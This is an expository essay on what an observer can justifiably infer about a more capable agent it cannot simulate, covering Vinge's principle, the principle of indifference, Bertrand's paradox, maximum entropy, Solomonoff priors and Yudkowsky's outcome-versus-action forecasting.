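# What an Outside Observer Can Justifiably Infer About an Agent They Cannot Model

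## The question and the three answers

An outside observer often has to form beliefs about an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, when they cannot simulate the agent or compute its choices, usually because it is more capable than they are. Decision theorists, game theorists and AI researchers have all asked what such an observer can justifiably believe and how they should act on those beliefs.

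The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. The magazine *Analog* printed his story "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966. Olson's *Singularity* describes it as the story of a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory whose intelligence a computer has raised to the human level. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The wiki entry *Vinge law* quotes Vinge's recollection from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, where he advises other writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise.

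Vinge later extended the point from fiction to forecasting. The best-known statement of the idea, his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), says that writers who extrapolated technology carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future". In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he gives a favourite comparison, that a time traveller could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

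The principle now named after Vinge is narrower than that. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The entry's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a spectator could work out which move Deep Blue would make in every position, the spectator could play those moves and would then play at least as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore has no way to work out its move in every position.

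*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the idea as a formal impossibility result, but it shows only that the weaker player cannot predict every move. Many single moves may still be easy to predict, and in a small enough domain the principle fails altogether. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies (*Cognitive uncontainability*, 2015).

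A reader of the Arbital entry raised a different objection, that anyone with pencil, paper and enough time could work through Deep Blue's program line by line and predict every move. This is correct, and it shows that the spectator in the argument lacks computation but not necessarily information. Time alone helps less when the observer does not have the program. In 1993 Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running very fast, from a strong kind that speed would not produce. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. The writer Larry Niven observed that a novelist can have a character solve in seconds a puzzle that took the novelist months, but that a character who thinks better as well as faster is still very hard to write.

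### What an observer may lack

Saying that an observer "cannot model" an agent may mean that the observer cannot predict its actions, does not know its goals, or does not know what actions are available to it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a beginner playing against a chess program on a phone cannot predict its moves, but knows that its goal is to win and which moves the rules allow.

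The beginner cannot say where the program will move, but knows that it is trying to win and can list every move the rules allow, such as the twenty available at the start of the game. The beginner also knows, as Yudkowsky remarks of a similar case, that the program will not reach out and upset the board. Now suppose that someone has switched the program to a teaching mode in which it sometimes lets its opponent win, and has not told the beginner. The beginner does not know the program's goal now, but can still list its legal moves. If the program is in check and has only one legal reply, the beginner can even predict its move exactly without knowing its goal.

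If a person with money on the game replaces the phone, the goal is again clear, but the list of possible actions is no longer reliable. The alignment wiki page *real is rich* gives examples of what such a player might do besides moving a piece: annoy the opponent, bribe or drug them, switch pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as though the opponent cheated.

An observer can be ignorant of an agent's goals in more than one way, because agents want things for different reasons. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012), gives the example of tax returns. Few people have any urge to fill one in, but most do so because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom also defends the orthogonality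 thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer who learns that an agent is brilliant still does not know what it wants. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, not how often each occurs, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply they are equally easy to build.

An observer may not know which actions are available to an agent. Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when observers cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The list of strategies may be too long to go through, as with the plans a chess program can build from legal moves, or it may have gaps. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness" to mean not knowing what the possibilities are, as distinct from not knowing which of them is actual. They imagine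 a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it does not. However carefully the conservationist weighs these two, the calculation will leave out the possibility that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself.

A gap of this kind can lead someone to a mistake even when their reasoning is sound. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) describes a game in which player A can either stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn to player B. A knows of one reply B could make, which would give A 0 and B 2. B also has another reply, which B would choose and which would leave A better off than stopping. A player who does not know about this second reply will stop, and will be reasoning correctly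 from what they know. The paper also allows for players who suspect that something is missing. Such a player's picture of the game includes a "virtual move", which stands for whatever the other side might do that the player cannot describe, and an estimate of how things would stand afterwards. Chess programs similarly search to a certain depth and then score the position they have reached. A virtual move can also affect behaviour. For example, a country that believes its enemy has some unknown technology may make peace overtures without any idea what the technology is.

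In the strong form of uncontainability, the observer would not recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. Someone from the tenth century could suggest cooling a house by diverting a stream through the living room. But if they saw the complete plans of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect cold air from it, because the design relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody then knew. *Strong uncontainability* gives this example and also an argument on the other side. Where people know the laws of a domain well, they can set limits on what an agent can do without listing every option it has. They can be confident, for example, that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

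Chess provides some support for the sceptics. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the strongest programs rediscovered many of the openings that people play, and they control the centre and guard the king as people do, but more effectively and consistently. This is a good reason not to expect unrecognisable strategies everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about domains where the observer does not know all the rules, which was the tenth-century householder's position. *real is rich* gives at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as narrow as those of a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. This figure is assumed rather than calculated.

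### What an observer may know

An observer who lacks some of these things will usually have others. The observer may know something about the agent's options, even if only that it can't take certain actions. The observer may also know how competent the agent is. Greater competence makes the outcome of the agent's efforts easier to predict but its individual actions harder to predict, a combination called Vingean uncertainty. The observer may also have a record of what the agent has done so far.

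An observer may also know how the agent came to exist, which can be useful before the agent has done anything. Bostrom points out that if designers can give a system the goal they intend, anyone who knows that intention can predict the system's goal. A digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives, although he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals may be able to guess some of its instrumental ones, if many different final goals favour the same means, a thesis Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

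### Probability and utility

Explaining how an observer can combine such pieces of knowledge requires a few terms from probability and decision theory. A probability distribution gives every possibility on a list a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Here they measure how strongly a person believes in each possibility. A prior is the distribution a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for dealing with the evidence. The person sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

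Suppose the beginner with the phone gives a probability of 0.6 to the program playing to win, 0.2 to it being in teaching mode, and 0.2 to it moving at random. The beginner then finds that the settings menu has no random mode, so the other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio is still three to one, which comes entirely from the prior because the menu gave no information about which of the two modes is on. When there is little evidence about an agent, much of what an observer believes comes from the prior in the same way, and people who start from different priors can look at the same evidence and still disagree.

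A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a cook deciding whether to add one more egg to an omelette when the egg may be rotten. Suppose a large omelette is worth 10 to the cook, a small one 7 and a ruined one 0. If the cook thinks the egg has a 0.9 probability of being fresh, adding it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than the 7 for leaving it out. At a probability of 0.7, the two options are equal. The cases in this report involve two separate utility functions, the observer's and the agent's. Observers can consult their own preferences, but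 the agent's utility function is one of the things they are trying to infer.

### Three answers

What should an observer believe or assume about an agent when they have little evidence? One answer is to give each possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another, so each of ten possible goals gets a probability of one tenth. This is called a uniform prior, and philosophers call the rule behind it the Principle of Indifference.

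Another answer is to assume the worst. The observer supposes that the agent will find any weakness, and takes the precaution whose worst possible result is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The wiki page *rich domain* recommends this attitude towards intelligences smarter than ours because they could seek out the tiniest loophole in our reasoning about safety.

Others start from the agent's origin. Evolution, training and other kinds of selection keep some behaviours and discard others, so an observer who knows the process can expect some goals and habits more than others before meeting the agent. An intelligent alien would be a product of evolution, and Bostrom writes that it would not be very surprising if it had motives related to food, temperature, injury or protecting its offspring.

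### Belief and decision

A belief about an agent is different from a decision about how to treat it. The belief is an estimate of what is true, such as how likely the agent is to want or do something. The decision also depends on what the observer stands to gain or lose, and on a rule for combining these stakes with the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly divides expected utility theory into probabilities, utilities and the norm that combines them, and critics have challenged each one while leaving the others in place.

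The omelette example shows that the components can vary independently. A second cook has hungry guests and no more eggs, and values a ruined omelette at −50. This cook agrees that the egg has a 0.9 probability of being fresh. Adding it now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is less than the 7 from leaving it out, so the cook leaves it out. A third cook, who follows maximin, leaves the egg out whenever it could be rotten, since a ruined omelette is worse than a small one. None of the three believes that the egg is probably rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a person who loathes the anxiety of gambling rightly refuses to bet on something they are very confident about.

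A precaution is therefore poor evidence of what the person taking it believes. A firm that audits every employee's expenses need not think that most of them are thieves. An observer may estimate an agent's goals from its training, conclude that it is probably harmless, and still choose safeguards by asking what would happen if it were not. The observer has already granted that the agent is probably harmless, so a critic of that choice has to dispute the size of the possible loss, the burden of the safeguards, or the decision rule. The observer needs a probability for each outcome to calculate expected utility, whereas maximin requires no probabilities but does require the observer to have identified the worst outcome of each option.

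## Spreading probability evenly over what an agent might do

The French mathematician Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, built his theory of chance on the idea behind the uniform prior. He reduced a question to a number of "equally possible" cases, about which we are equally undecided. The probability of an event is the number of cases that favour it divided by the total number of cases. A die has six cases and three of them are even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named this idea the principle of indifference. His 1921 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), makes the equal probabilities relative to what we know.

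Defenders of the principle argue that assigning any other probabilities amounts to claiming knowledge. If a prize is behind one of three doors, someone who gives the left door a probability of 0.5 must think that something favours it. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) also cites the principle's past success. James Clerk Maxwell had no data on how often molecules have any particular position or velocity, but by judging which cases were equally possible he predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments later confirmed it.

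Critics reply that the principle may be circular, since it is hard to define being equally undecided except as assigning equal probabilities. They also doubt that people are ever as ignorant as the principle requires. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton imagines two coins on display. If someone tossed them fairly, the probability of one head and one tail is 1/2. But if a collector of rare coins laid them out, one head and one tail is very likely, because the collector probably wanted visitors to see both sides. An observer who knows nothing about how the coins got there cannot justify the 1/2 by appeal to fair tossing.

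The answer also depends on how the observer lists the alternatives. Norton retells Keynes's example of a book we have not seen. We have no more reason to think it is red than to think it is not, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and the three add up to more than 1. Applying the principle only to the most detailed list of alternatives does not solve the problem, because colours form a continuous range and have no most detailed list. Dividing that range into equal intervals of wavelength does not help either, because equal intervals of frequency would be just as reasonable and give a different answer. The intervals from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 are equally wide in wavelength, but the first is more than twice as wide in frequency.

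### Bertrand's chord

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then pick a random chord, meaning a straight line that joins two points of the circle. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? Bertrand worked it out by three methods:

- Start the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat every direction into the circle as equally probable. The directions span 180 degrees, and the two sides that meet at the corner divide them into three angles of 60 degrees. The chord is longer than a side only if it falls inside the middle angle, so the probability is 1/3.
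- Choose a radius, pick a point on it with every distance from the centre equally probable, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle lie half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre than that are longer. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a point inside the circle, with equal areas equally probable, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre. That inner circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

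Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference. On this account, the principle requires only that turning the circle make no difference.

Jaynes thought Bertrand's question did have one answer. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question does not mention the circle's size or exact position, so Jaynes reasoned that a definite answer cannot change when the circle shrinks a little or moves a little to one side. He called this indifference between problems, as opposed to indifference between events. If we know the same things about two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both.

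He worked with the midpoint of the chord. For the answer not to depend on the circle's size, the probability density of a midpoint at distance r from the centre of a circle of radius R must have the form

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive number q. The probability that the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre is then (1/2)^q. Bertrand's 1/3 comes from a density that does not have this form, so Jaynes rejected it. His 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and his 1/4 to q = 2. Jaynes then moved the circle sideways. A straw that crosses the circle in both positions has a different midpoint in each, and the probabilities agree only if q = 1, which leaves 1/2 as the answer. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws at a circle five inches across. The chords from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

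In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, the physicist Alon Drory (2015) objects that Jaynes settled the answer when he chose to toss straws, because the same symmetries give two other answers when the chords are produced differently. Suppose that someone throws darts instead and makes each dart the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it is and the chord through it changes, whereas a straw's line stays where it is and the chord's midpoint changes. Indifference to the circle's position now requires q = 2, and the answer is 1/4. Drory also gets 1/3 by having a person spin a needle at the centre, walk in the direction it points until they reach the circle, spin it again there and draw a line along it.

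Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, finds only two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to show, as Jaynes tried to, that the problem is well posed, and the other is to distinguish several problems that Bertrand's wording conflates. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends a version of the second strategy and proves that indifference alone is not enough. If cutting a line segment into equal pieces and reordering them never changes the probabilities, the distribution must be uniform. But squeezing the left half into half its length and stretching the right half to fill the gap puts the left half's probability of 1/2 on a quarter of the line, so the distribution is no longer uniform. No distribution can therefore stay the same under both kinds of change. Someone has to decide which pieces count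 as the same size, and Sassoli de Bianchi argues that this must come from a model of the physical process.

Suppose we do not know how a person tosses the straws and want to average over all the ways they might do it. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that, once someone has specified the sizes of the parts of the line, every such average is uniform, provided it does not favour one part over another of the same size.

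Jaynes explained that his experiment worked because people who cannot aim well enough to be sure of hitting the circle also cannot produce different patterns of chords on two circles that are slightly apart. He granted that a very precise machine could produce any distribution of chord lengths on a given circle, and that a card shuffler with enough control could keep part of the original order. His invariance argument therefore applies when nobody has the skill to change the result, but a capable agent may well have that skill.

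### Maximum entropy

Often an observer knows something, though not enough to fix every probability. Jaynes's maximum-entropy method extends the principle of indifference to these cases. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is 0 when one possibility has a probability of 1, and is highest, at log n, when all n possibilities are equally probable. To use the maximum entropy method, an observer writes down what they know as constraints, usually on averages, and picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them. If there are no constraints, this is the uniform prior. The method can also be justified as a precaution against the worst case. However, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Principle of Maximum Entropy* points out, the user must first identify the possible states, so the method doesn't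 help an observer whose list of the agent's options has gaps.

Jaynes illustrated the method with a die problem in lectures at Brandeis in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces it. Someone has tossed a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. We have to assign a probability to each number on the next toss.

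One distribution with the right average gives 1/2 to four and 1/2 to five. But it also rules out the other four numbers, and nothing we have heard justifies that. Its entropy is only 0.69, using natural logarithms. To find the highest entropy, suppose we take a little probability from four and give half of it to three and half to five. This leaves the total and the average unchanged. At the maximum, a tiny shift of this kind can no longer raise the entropy, and for that p₃ × p₅ must equal p₄². The same goes for any three neighbouring numbers, so each probability is the one before it multiplied by a constant factor. For the average to be 4.5, the factor has to be about 1.45:

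| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.348 |

The entropy is now 1.61, compared with 1.79 for a fair die.

Frieden (1985) disputes this answer. In *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, he solved the problem by Bayesian estimation and reached solutions that differ radically from Jaynes's and that he found much more probable. The answer depends on what one spreads probability evenly over. If all sequences of tosses are equally likely to begin with, the result is close to the table, because most long sequences that average 4.5 contain the six numbers in roughly those proportions. A uniform prior over the ways a die could be biased gives a different answer.

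### Four uniform priors for one agent

The same difficulty arises with an agent. For example, a robot in a corridor will go through one of four doors. The first three lead to a garden and the fourth to a roof. An observer who knows nothing else wants to estimate the probability that the robot ends up on the roof.

The observer could spread probability evenly over the four actions, which gives 1/4, or over the two outcomes, which gives 1/2.

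They could also spread probability evenly over utility functions. If a utility function gives each outcome either 0 or 1, there are four of them. One favours the roof, one favours the garden, and the other two make the robot indifferent. If the robot picks a door at random when indifferent, the probability of the roof is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8.

Or the observer could spread probability over programs. Suppose the robot starts at the first door and its program has three instructions, each of which is either "stay" or "move one door along". There are eight such programs, and the robot reaches the fourth door only if all three instructions are "move", so the probability that it ends up there is 1/8.

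| Uniform prior over | Equally probable cases | Probability of the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 doors | 1/4 |
| Outcomes | garden, roof | 1/2 |
| Utility functions | 4 | 3/8 |
| Programs | 8 | 1/8 |

The observer has the same information in every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terrence Fine on the problem: people who are truly ignorant about some alternatives are also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities for each. If a builder adds a fifth door that leads to the garden, the uniform prior over actions lowers the probability that the robot goes to the roof from 1/4 to 1/5, although a robot that wants to reach the roof would ignore the new door.

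The observer can't settle the matter by using the most detailed of the four lists, because a program is not a more detailed description of a utility function, and many programs do not pursue any goal. Norton uses a diamond-shaped board of thirteen squares to show that a short, complete list does not guarantee agreement either. The rows contain one, three, five, three and one squares, and so do the columns. If someone has chosen a square and we are indifferent between the five rows, the single squares at the top and bottom each have a probability of 1/5. Both lie in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5, whereas indifference between the columns would give it 1/5.

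Each row of the robot table would be right for some robot. The probability of 1/4 is right for a robot that picks a door by drawing lots, and 1/8 is right for one whose programmer tossed a coin for each instruction. So the observer needs some idea of how the robot came to act as it does, just as Sassoli de Bianchi needs a model of how the chord is produced. The same choice of how to spread probability arises in arguments that count the possible goals of AI systems, and in theorems that assume a symmetric distribution over utility functions.

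Some critics of the principle conclude that an ignorant observer should not assign a single probability to each possibility. Norton accepts that we should treat alternatives alike when we have no reason to prefer one, but he rejects representing this with equal probabilities. He would give "the roof", "the garden" and each door the same degree of support. These degrees do not add up as probabilities do, so the observer could not use them to calculate an expected utility.

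### Weighting programs by length

The robot's programs all had three instructions, but real programs have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them. A uniform prior over all programs does not exist, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If each program had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving shorter programs more weight. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one. To make a forecast, an observer keeps the programs whose output matches everything the agent has done so far, and compares the total weight of those that produce each possible next action. This prior favours simple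 explanations but gives some weight to every pattern a computer could produce.

A program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day, and a language has only three programs: 0 for "always the garden", 10 for "always the roof" and 11 for "alternate, starting with the garden". Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. On the first day the robot goes to the garden, which rules out "always the roof". The remaining weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the probability that it goes to the garden again is 2/3. If the language had used 0 for alternating and 10 for "always the garden", the probability that it goes to the roof next would be 2/3 after the same visit.

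For general-purpose programming languages, this disagreement is limited. If a translator from one language to another takes c bits, any program in the first has a counterpart in the second that is at most c bits longer, so its weight falls by a factor of at most 2^c. A long enough record of the agent's behaviour will outweigh any fixed factor, but a translator of only 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30, and an observer who has just met the agent has no such record. Choosing one correct language would remove the problem. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's earlier attempts to derive probabilities from logic also depended on the choice of language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people think the search for a canonical one is hopeless.

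Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, also because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce a given output. Existing approximations involve running large numbers of programs, and an observer who cannot simulate even one capable agent is badly placed to do that.

### Competence as a constraint

An observer often knows that an agent is good at what it does, but a uniform prior over the agent's actions leaves this out. If a chess player has thirty legal moves and one of them is checkmate, the prior gives the mating move a probability of 1/30, whether the player is a grandmaster or a beginner.

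Maximum entropy offers a way to include competence. Let Q(a) be the value of action a to the agent, meaning the expected utility it can get by starting with a. Suppose that the observer knows Q for every action and also knows how well the agent does on average. This is the die problem again, with the value of an action in place of the number on the die, and the distribution with the highest entropy has the same form:

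P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / [exp(βQ(a₁)) + … + exp(βQ(aₙ))]

The number β depends on the known average. If the agent does no better than it would by choosing at random, β is 0 and all actions are equally probable. The better the agent does, the larger β becomes, and the more probability goes to the best action.

For example, suppose that three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0, and that the agent gets 0.8 on average. Only the first action contributes to the average, so its probability must be 0.8. The observer knows nothing that distinguishes the other two, and entropy is highest when they split the remaining 0.2 equally. The forecast is therefore 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the formula, exp(β) is 8, so β is about 2.08.

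Ziebart and colleagues used this model in 2008 for inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what an agent values from what it does. They applied it to whole sequences of actions, such as the routes taxi drivers took through Pittsburgh. Many sets of preferences can fit the same routes, so the researchers required the model to match the drivers' average use of features such as types of road, and otherwise kept the entropy as high as possible. In the resulting model, routes of equal value are equally probable, and better routes are exponentially more probable than worse ones. The model suits taxi drivers because a researcher with a map can list the routes and measure their features.

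An observer facing a superior agent cannot calculate Q for each action, because they would have to know what the agent wants and what each action would lead to, including how the agent would follow it up. By the Deep Blue argument, a weaker chess player cannot do this in every position. The observer also assigns zero probability to any action missing from their list.

Using a rough estimate of Q can be worse than using none. Suppose the observer in the example wrongly thinks the second action is the valuable one. They give it a probability of 0.8 and leave 0.1 for the first action, which the agent takes 80% of the time. A uniform prior would have given the first action 1/3. If the agent were better and averaged 0.98, the observer would give 0.01 to an action the agent takes 98% of the time. The observer's correct belief about the agent's competence makes the forecast worse because they are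 wrong about which action is best.

A more careful observer might admit that they cannot tell which of the three actions is worth 1, and give each a 1/3 probability of being that action. The chance that the agent takes any particular action is then 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3. This matches the uniform prior over actions, even though the observer knows exactly how competent the agent is. The observer can still be 80% confident that the agent will take whichever action is worth 1.

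## Predicting the result without predicting the actions

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considered whether an observer knows anything useful if they expect an agent to choose well but cannot say what it will choose. When he tried to guess Kasparov's next move, he could only look for the move he himself thought best. He would have done the same for "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster who was not in the running for world champion. His forecasts for the two players were therefore identical in every position, even though he believed Kasparov was the better player.

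Yudkowsky answers that this belief is about how the game will end. Someone who knows nothing about the players might assign a probability of 1/3 each to a Kasparov win, a draw and a win for Mr. G. Someone who thinks Kasparov is better might assign 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The second forecast is vague about where the pieces will be, because a vast number of final positions are wins for Kasparov. But the person making it takes a risk that someone merely disguising their ignorance would not, because the first forecast will turn out to be better if Mr. G wins.

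He writes that "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence", and gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell at each junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city.

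Many forecasts also predict the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives its face at every minute in between. The airport forecast gives only the destination, and we can make it without knowing the starting point. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is about this combination of a predictable outcome and unpredictable actions.

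### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 will be played, so things the observer calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, which makes the observer well calibrated. Calibration is an easy standard to meet. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* compares two people who answer ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of each answer and gets one wrong, and the other is 80% sure and gets two wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first is better at telling true from false. An observer who knows some chess can likewise do better than giving every move 5%, by assigning less probability to moves that lose the queen for nothing.

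A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, chooses each move at random, using the probabilities that the observer would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, and equally well calibrated. But the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Yudkowsky's original version used his own guesses about Kasparov's moves, and he pointed out that the randomised player would be much worse than Yudkowsky himself. It would only sometimes play the best move Yudkowsky could see, which he would always play himself, because he was never very sure that Kasparov would choose it. It would also occasionally play a dreadful move.

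The earlier example of an agent with three actions worth 1, 0 and 0 shows how this is possible. The observer gave each action a probability of 1/3, but was 80% confident that the agent would take the action worth 1. A player that chose at random using the observer's probabilities would take that action only a third of the time.

Now suppose the observer works out which action is valuable. To stay consistent, they have to raise its probability to 0.8. The randomised player then also takes it 80% of the time, so the two players are equally good.

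The same thing happens in a full game of chess. Against a given opponent, the probability of any complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so two players with the same probabilities in every position should have the same chance of winning. An observer who could multiply out every possible game would see that their forecasts of Deep Blue's moves conflict with their confidence that it will win, and would have to change one of them. No human can do this, because forty turns with 20 options each give one player about 10^52 possible sequences of moves. The comparison therefore only works if the observer is not "logically omniscient", meaning that they don't know everything that follows from their own beliefs. In a card game, hidden cards could produce a similar gap even for a perfect reasoner, but in chess both players see the whole board.

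A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* describes a similar case in numerical computing. A programmer can track possible errors by storing a lower and an upper limit for every number. In a long calculation that slowly converges on the right answer, these limits can grow far apart even though the error is small, because working them out one step at a time ignores that the steps correct one another.

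The observer should also react differently to a surprising move from Deep Blue than to one from RandomBlue. Suppose they think that one move would give Deep Blue a 70% chance of winning and another only 30%, and Deep Blue plays the second. Deep Blue chooses whichever move it rates highest, so either the first move was worse than it looked or the second is better. Since the second move also had to beat all the others, it is probably much better than the observer thought, and they should expect to lose sooner. RandomBlue chooses moves regardless of how good they are, so if it plays the same move, the observer has no reason to revise the 30% and can expect to win.

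The observer should worry more about Deep Blue's choice if it had good alternatives. If it gives up its queen despite having several good moves, there is probably a trap. In a lost position, the sacrifice only has to be better than the other bad moves.

An observer can't tell whether they are playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue from how improbable the moves are, because both players make each move with the same probability. They can learn more from the result. Suppose they initially think either opponent is equally likely, and that Deep Blue would beat them 99% of the time and RandomBlue 1% of the time. After one loss, the probability that they were playing Deep Blue is 99%.

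### What the inference needs

To predict the result, the observer has to know the agent's goal. The beginner in the earlier example thought the chess program was playing to win with probability 0.75 and was in teaching mode with probability 0.25. Suppose the program wins 98% of the time when it plays to win and half the time in teaching mode. The beginner's probability of losing is then 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.86. If the program always won when playing to win, this would rise only to 0.875. Greater skill cannot make up for doubt about the goal. If the friend in the car is secretly driving to a surprise party, being a good driver makes it less likely that the passenger will catch the plane.

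The agent must also be competent at the task. The passenger needs to believe that the friend can plan a route and knows the city well enough, but does not need to know the city themselves. Kasparov's chess record would not show that he could find his way around the city. If the agent has an opponent, it must also be skilled enough to beat that opponent. Kasparov and Deep Blue are both brilliant players trying to win, so a spectator cannot predict the winner of their match from the skill of either one alone.

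Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a better player in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, an amateur, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master. Players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results, and a player's expected score against an opponent is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

The master is rated 2400, so Mr. Humman would need a rating of about 2330, and he is nowhere near that. He protests that no single number can describe how he plays, since some players are good at one tactic and others at another. A young woman called Tessa replies that a rating does not have to describe anything in a player's head. It is useful because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. The master adds that chess is much smaller than the world, so one player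 can simply be better at it than another. An observer has less reason to expect such a clear ranking in wider domains.

The domain also has to be rich enough for the agent to find moves that the observer would not. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, the observer can easily predict the result, but can often predict the moves too.

### When the goal is unknown

In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming metal machine. Its gears mesh perfectly, and its cables are superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. He has no idea what the machine is for, but he is sure an intelligence designed it.

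He can recognise the design because the parts solve problems common to many different goals. Metal is hard and keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone who wants something to keep working. Gears carry force, and cables carry electricity, to where a machine uses them, whatever the machine is for. As Arbital points out, an observer may therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals.

This inference depends on the observer's prior. If the observer thought the aliens were equally likely to want any arrangement of matter, a heap of dust would be as good a candidate for a machine as the gears. Yudkowsky assumes instead that the aliens' goals have some order, and in particular that they don't change at random from moment to moment. Aliens whose goals constantly changed would have little use for a durable machine. The same assumption lets the observer learn about the goals. An observer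 who finds the aliens making cheesecakes at many times and places can conclude that they like cheesecake, rather than treat the pattern as a coincidence.

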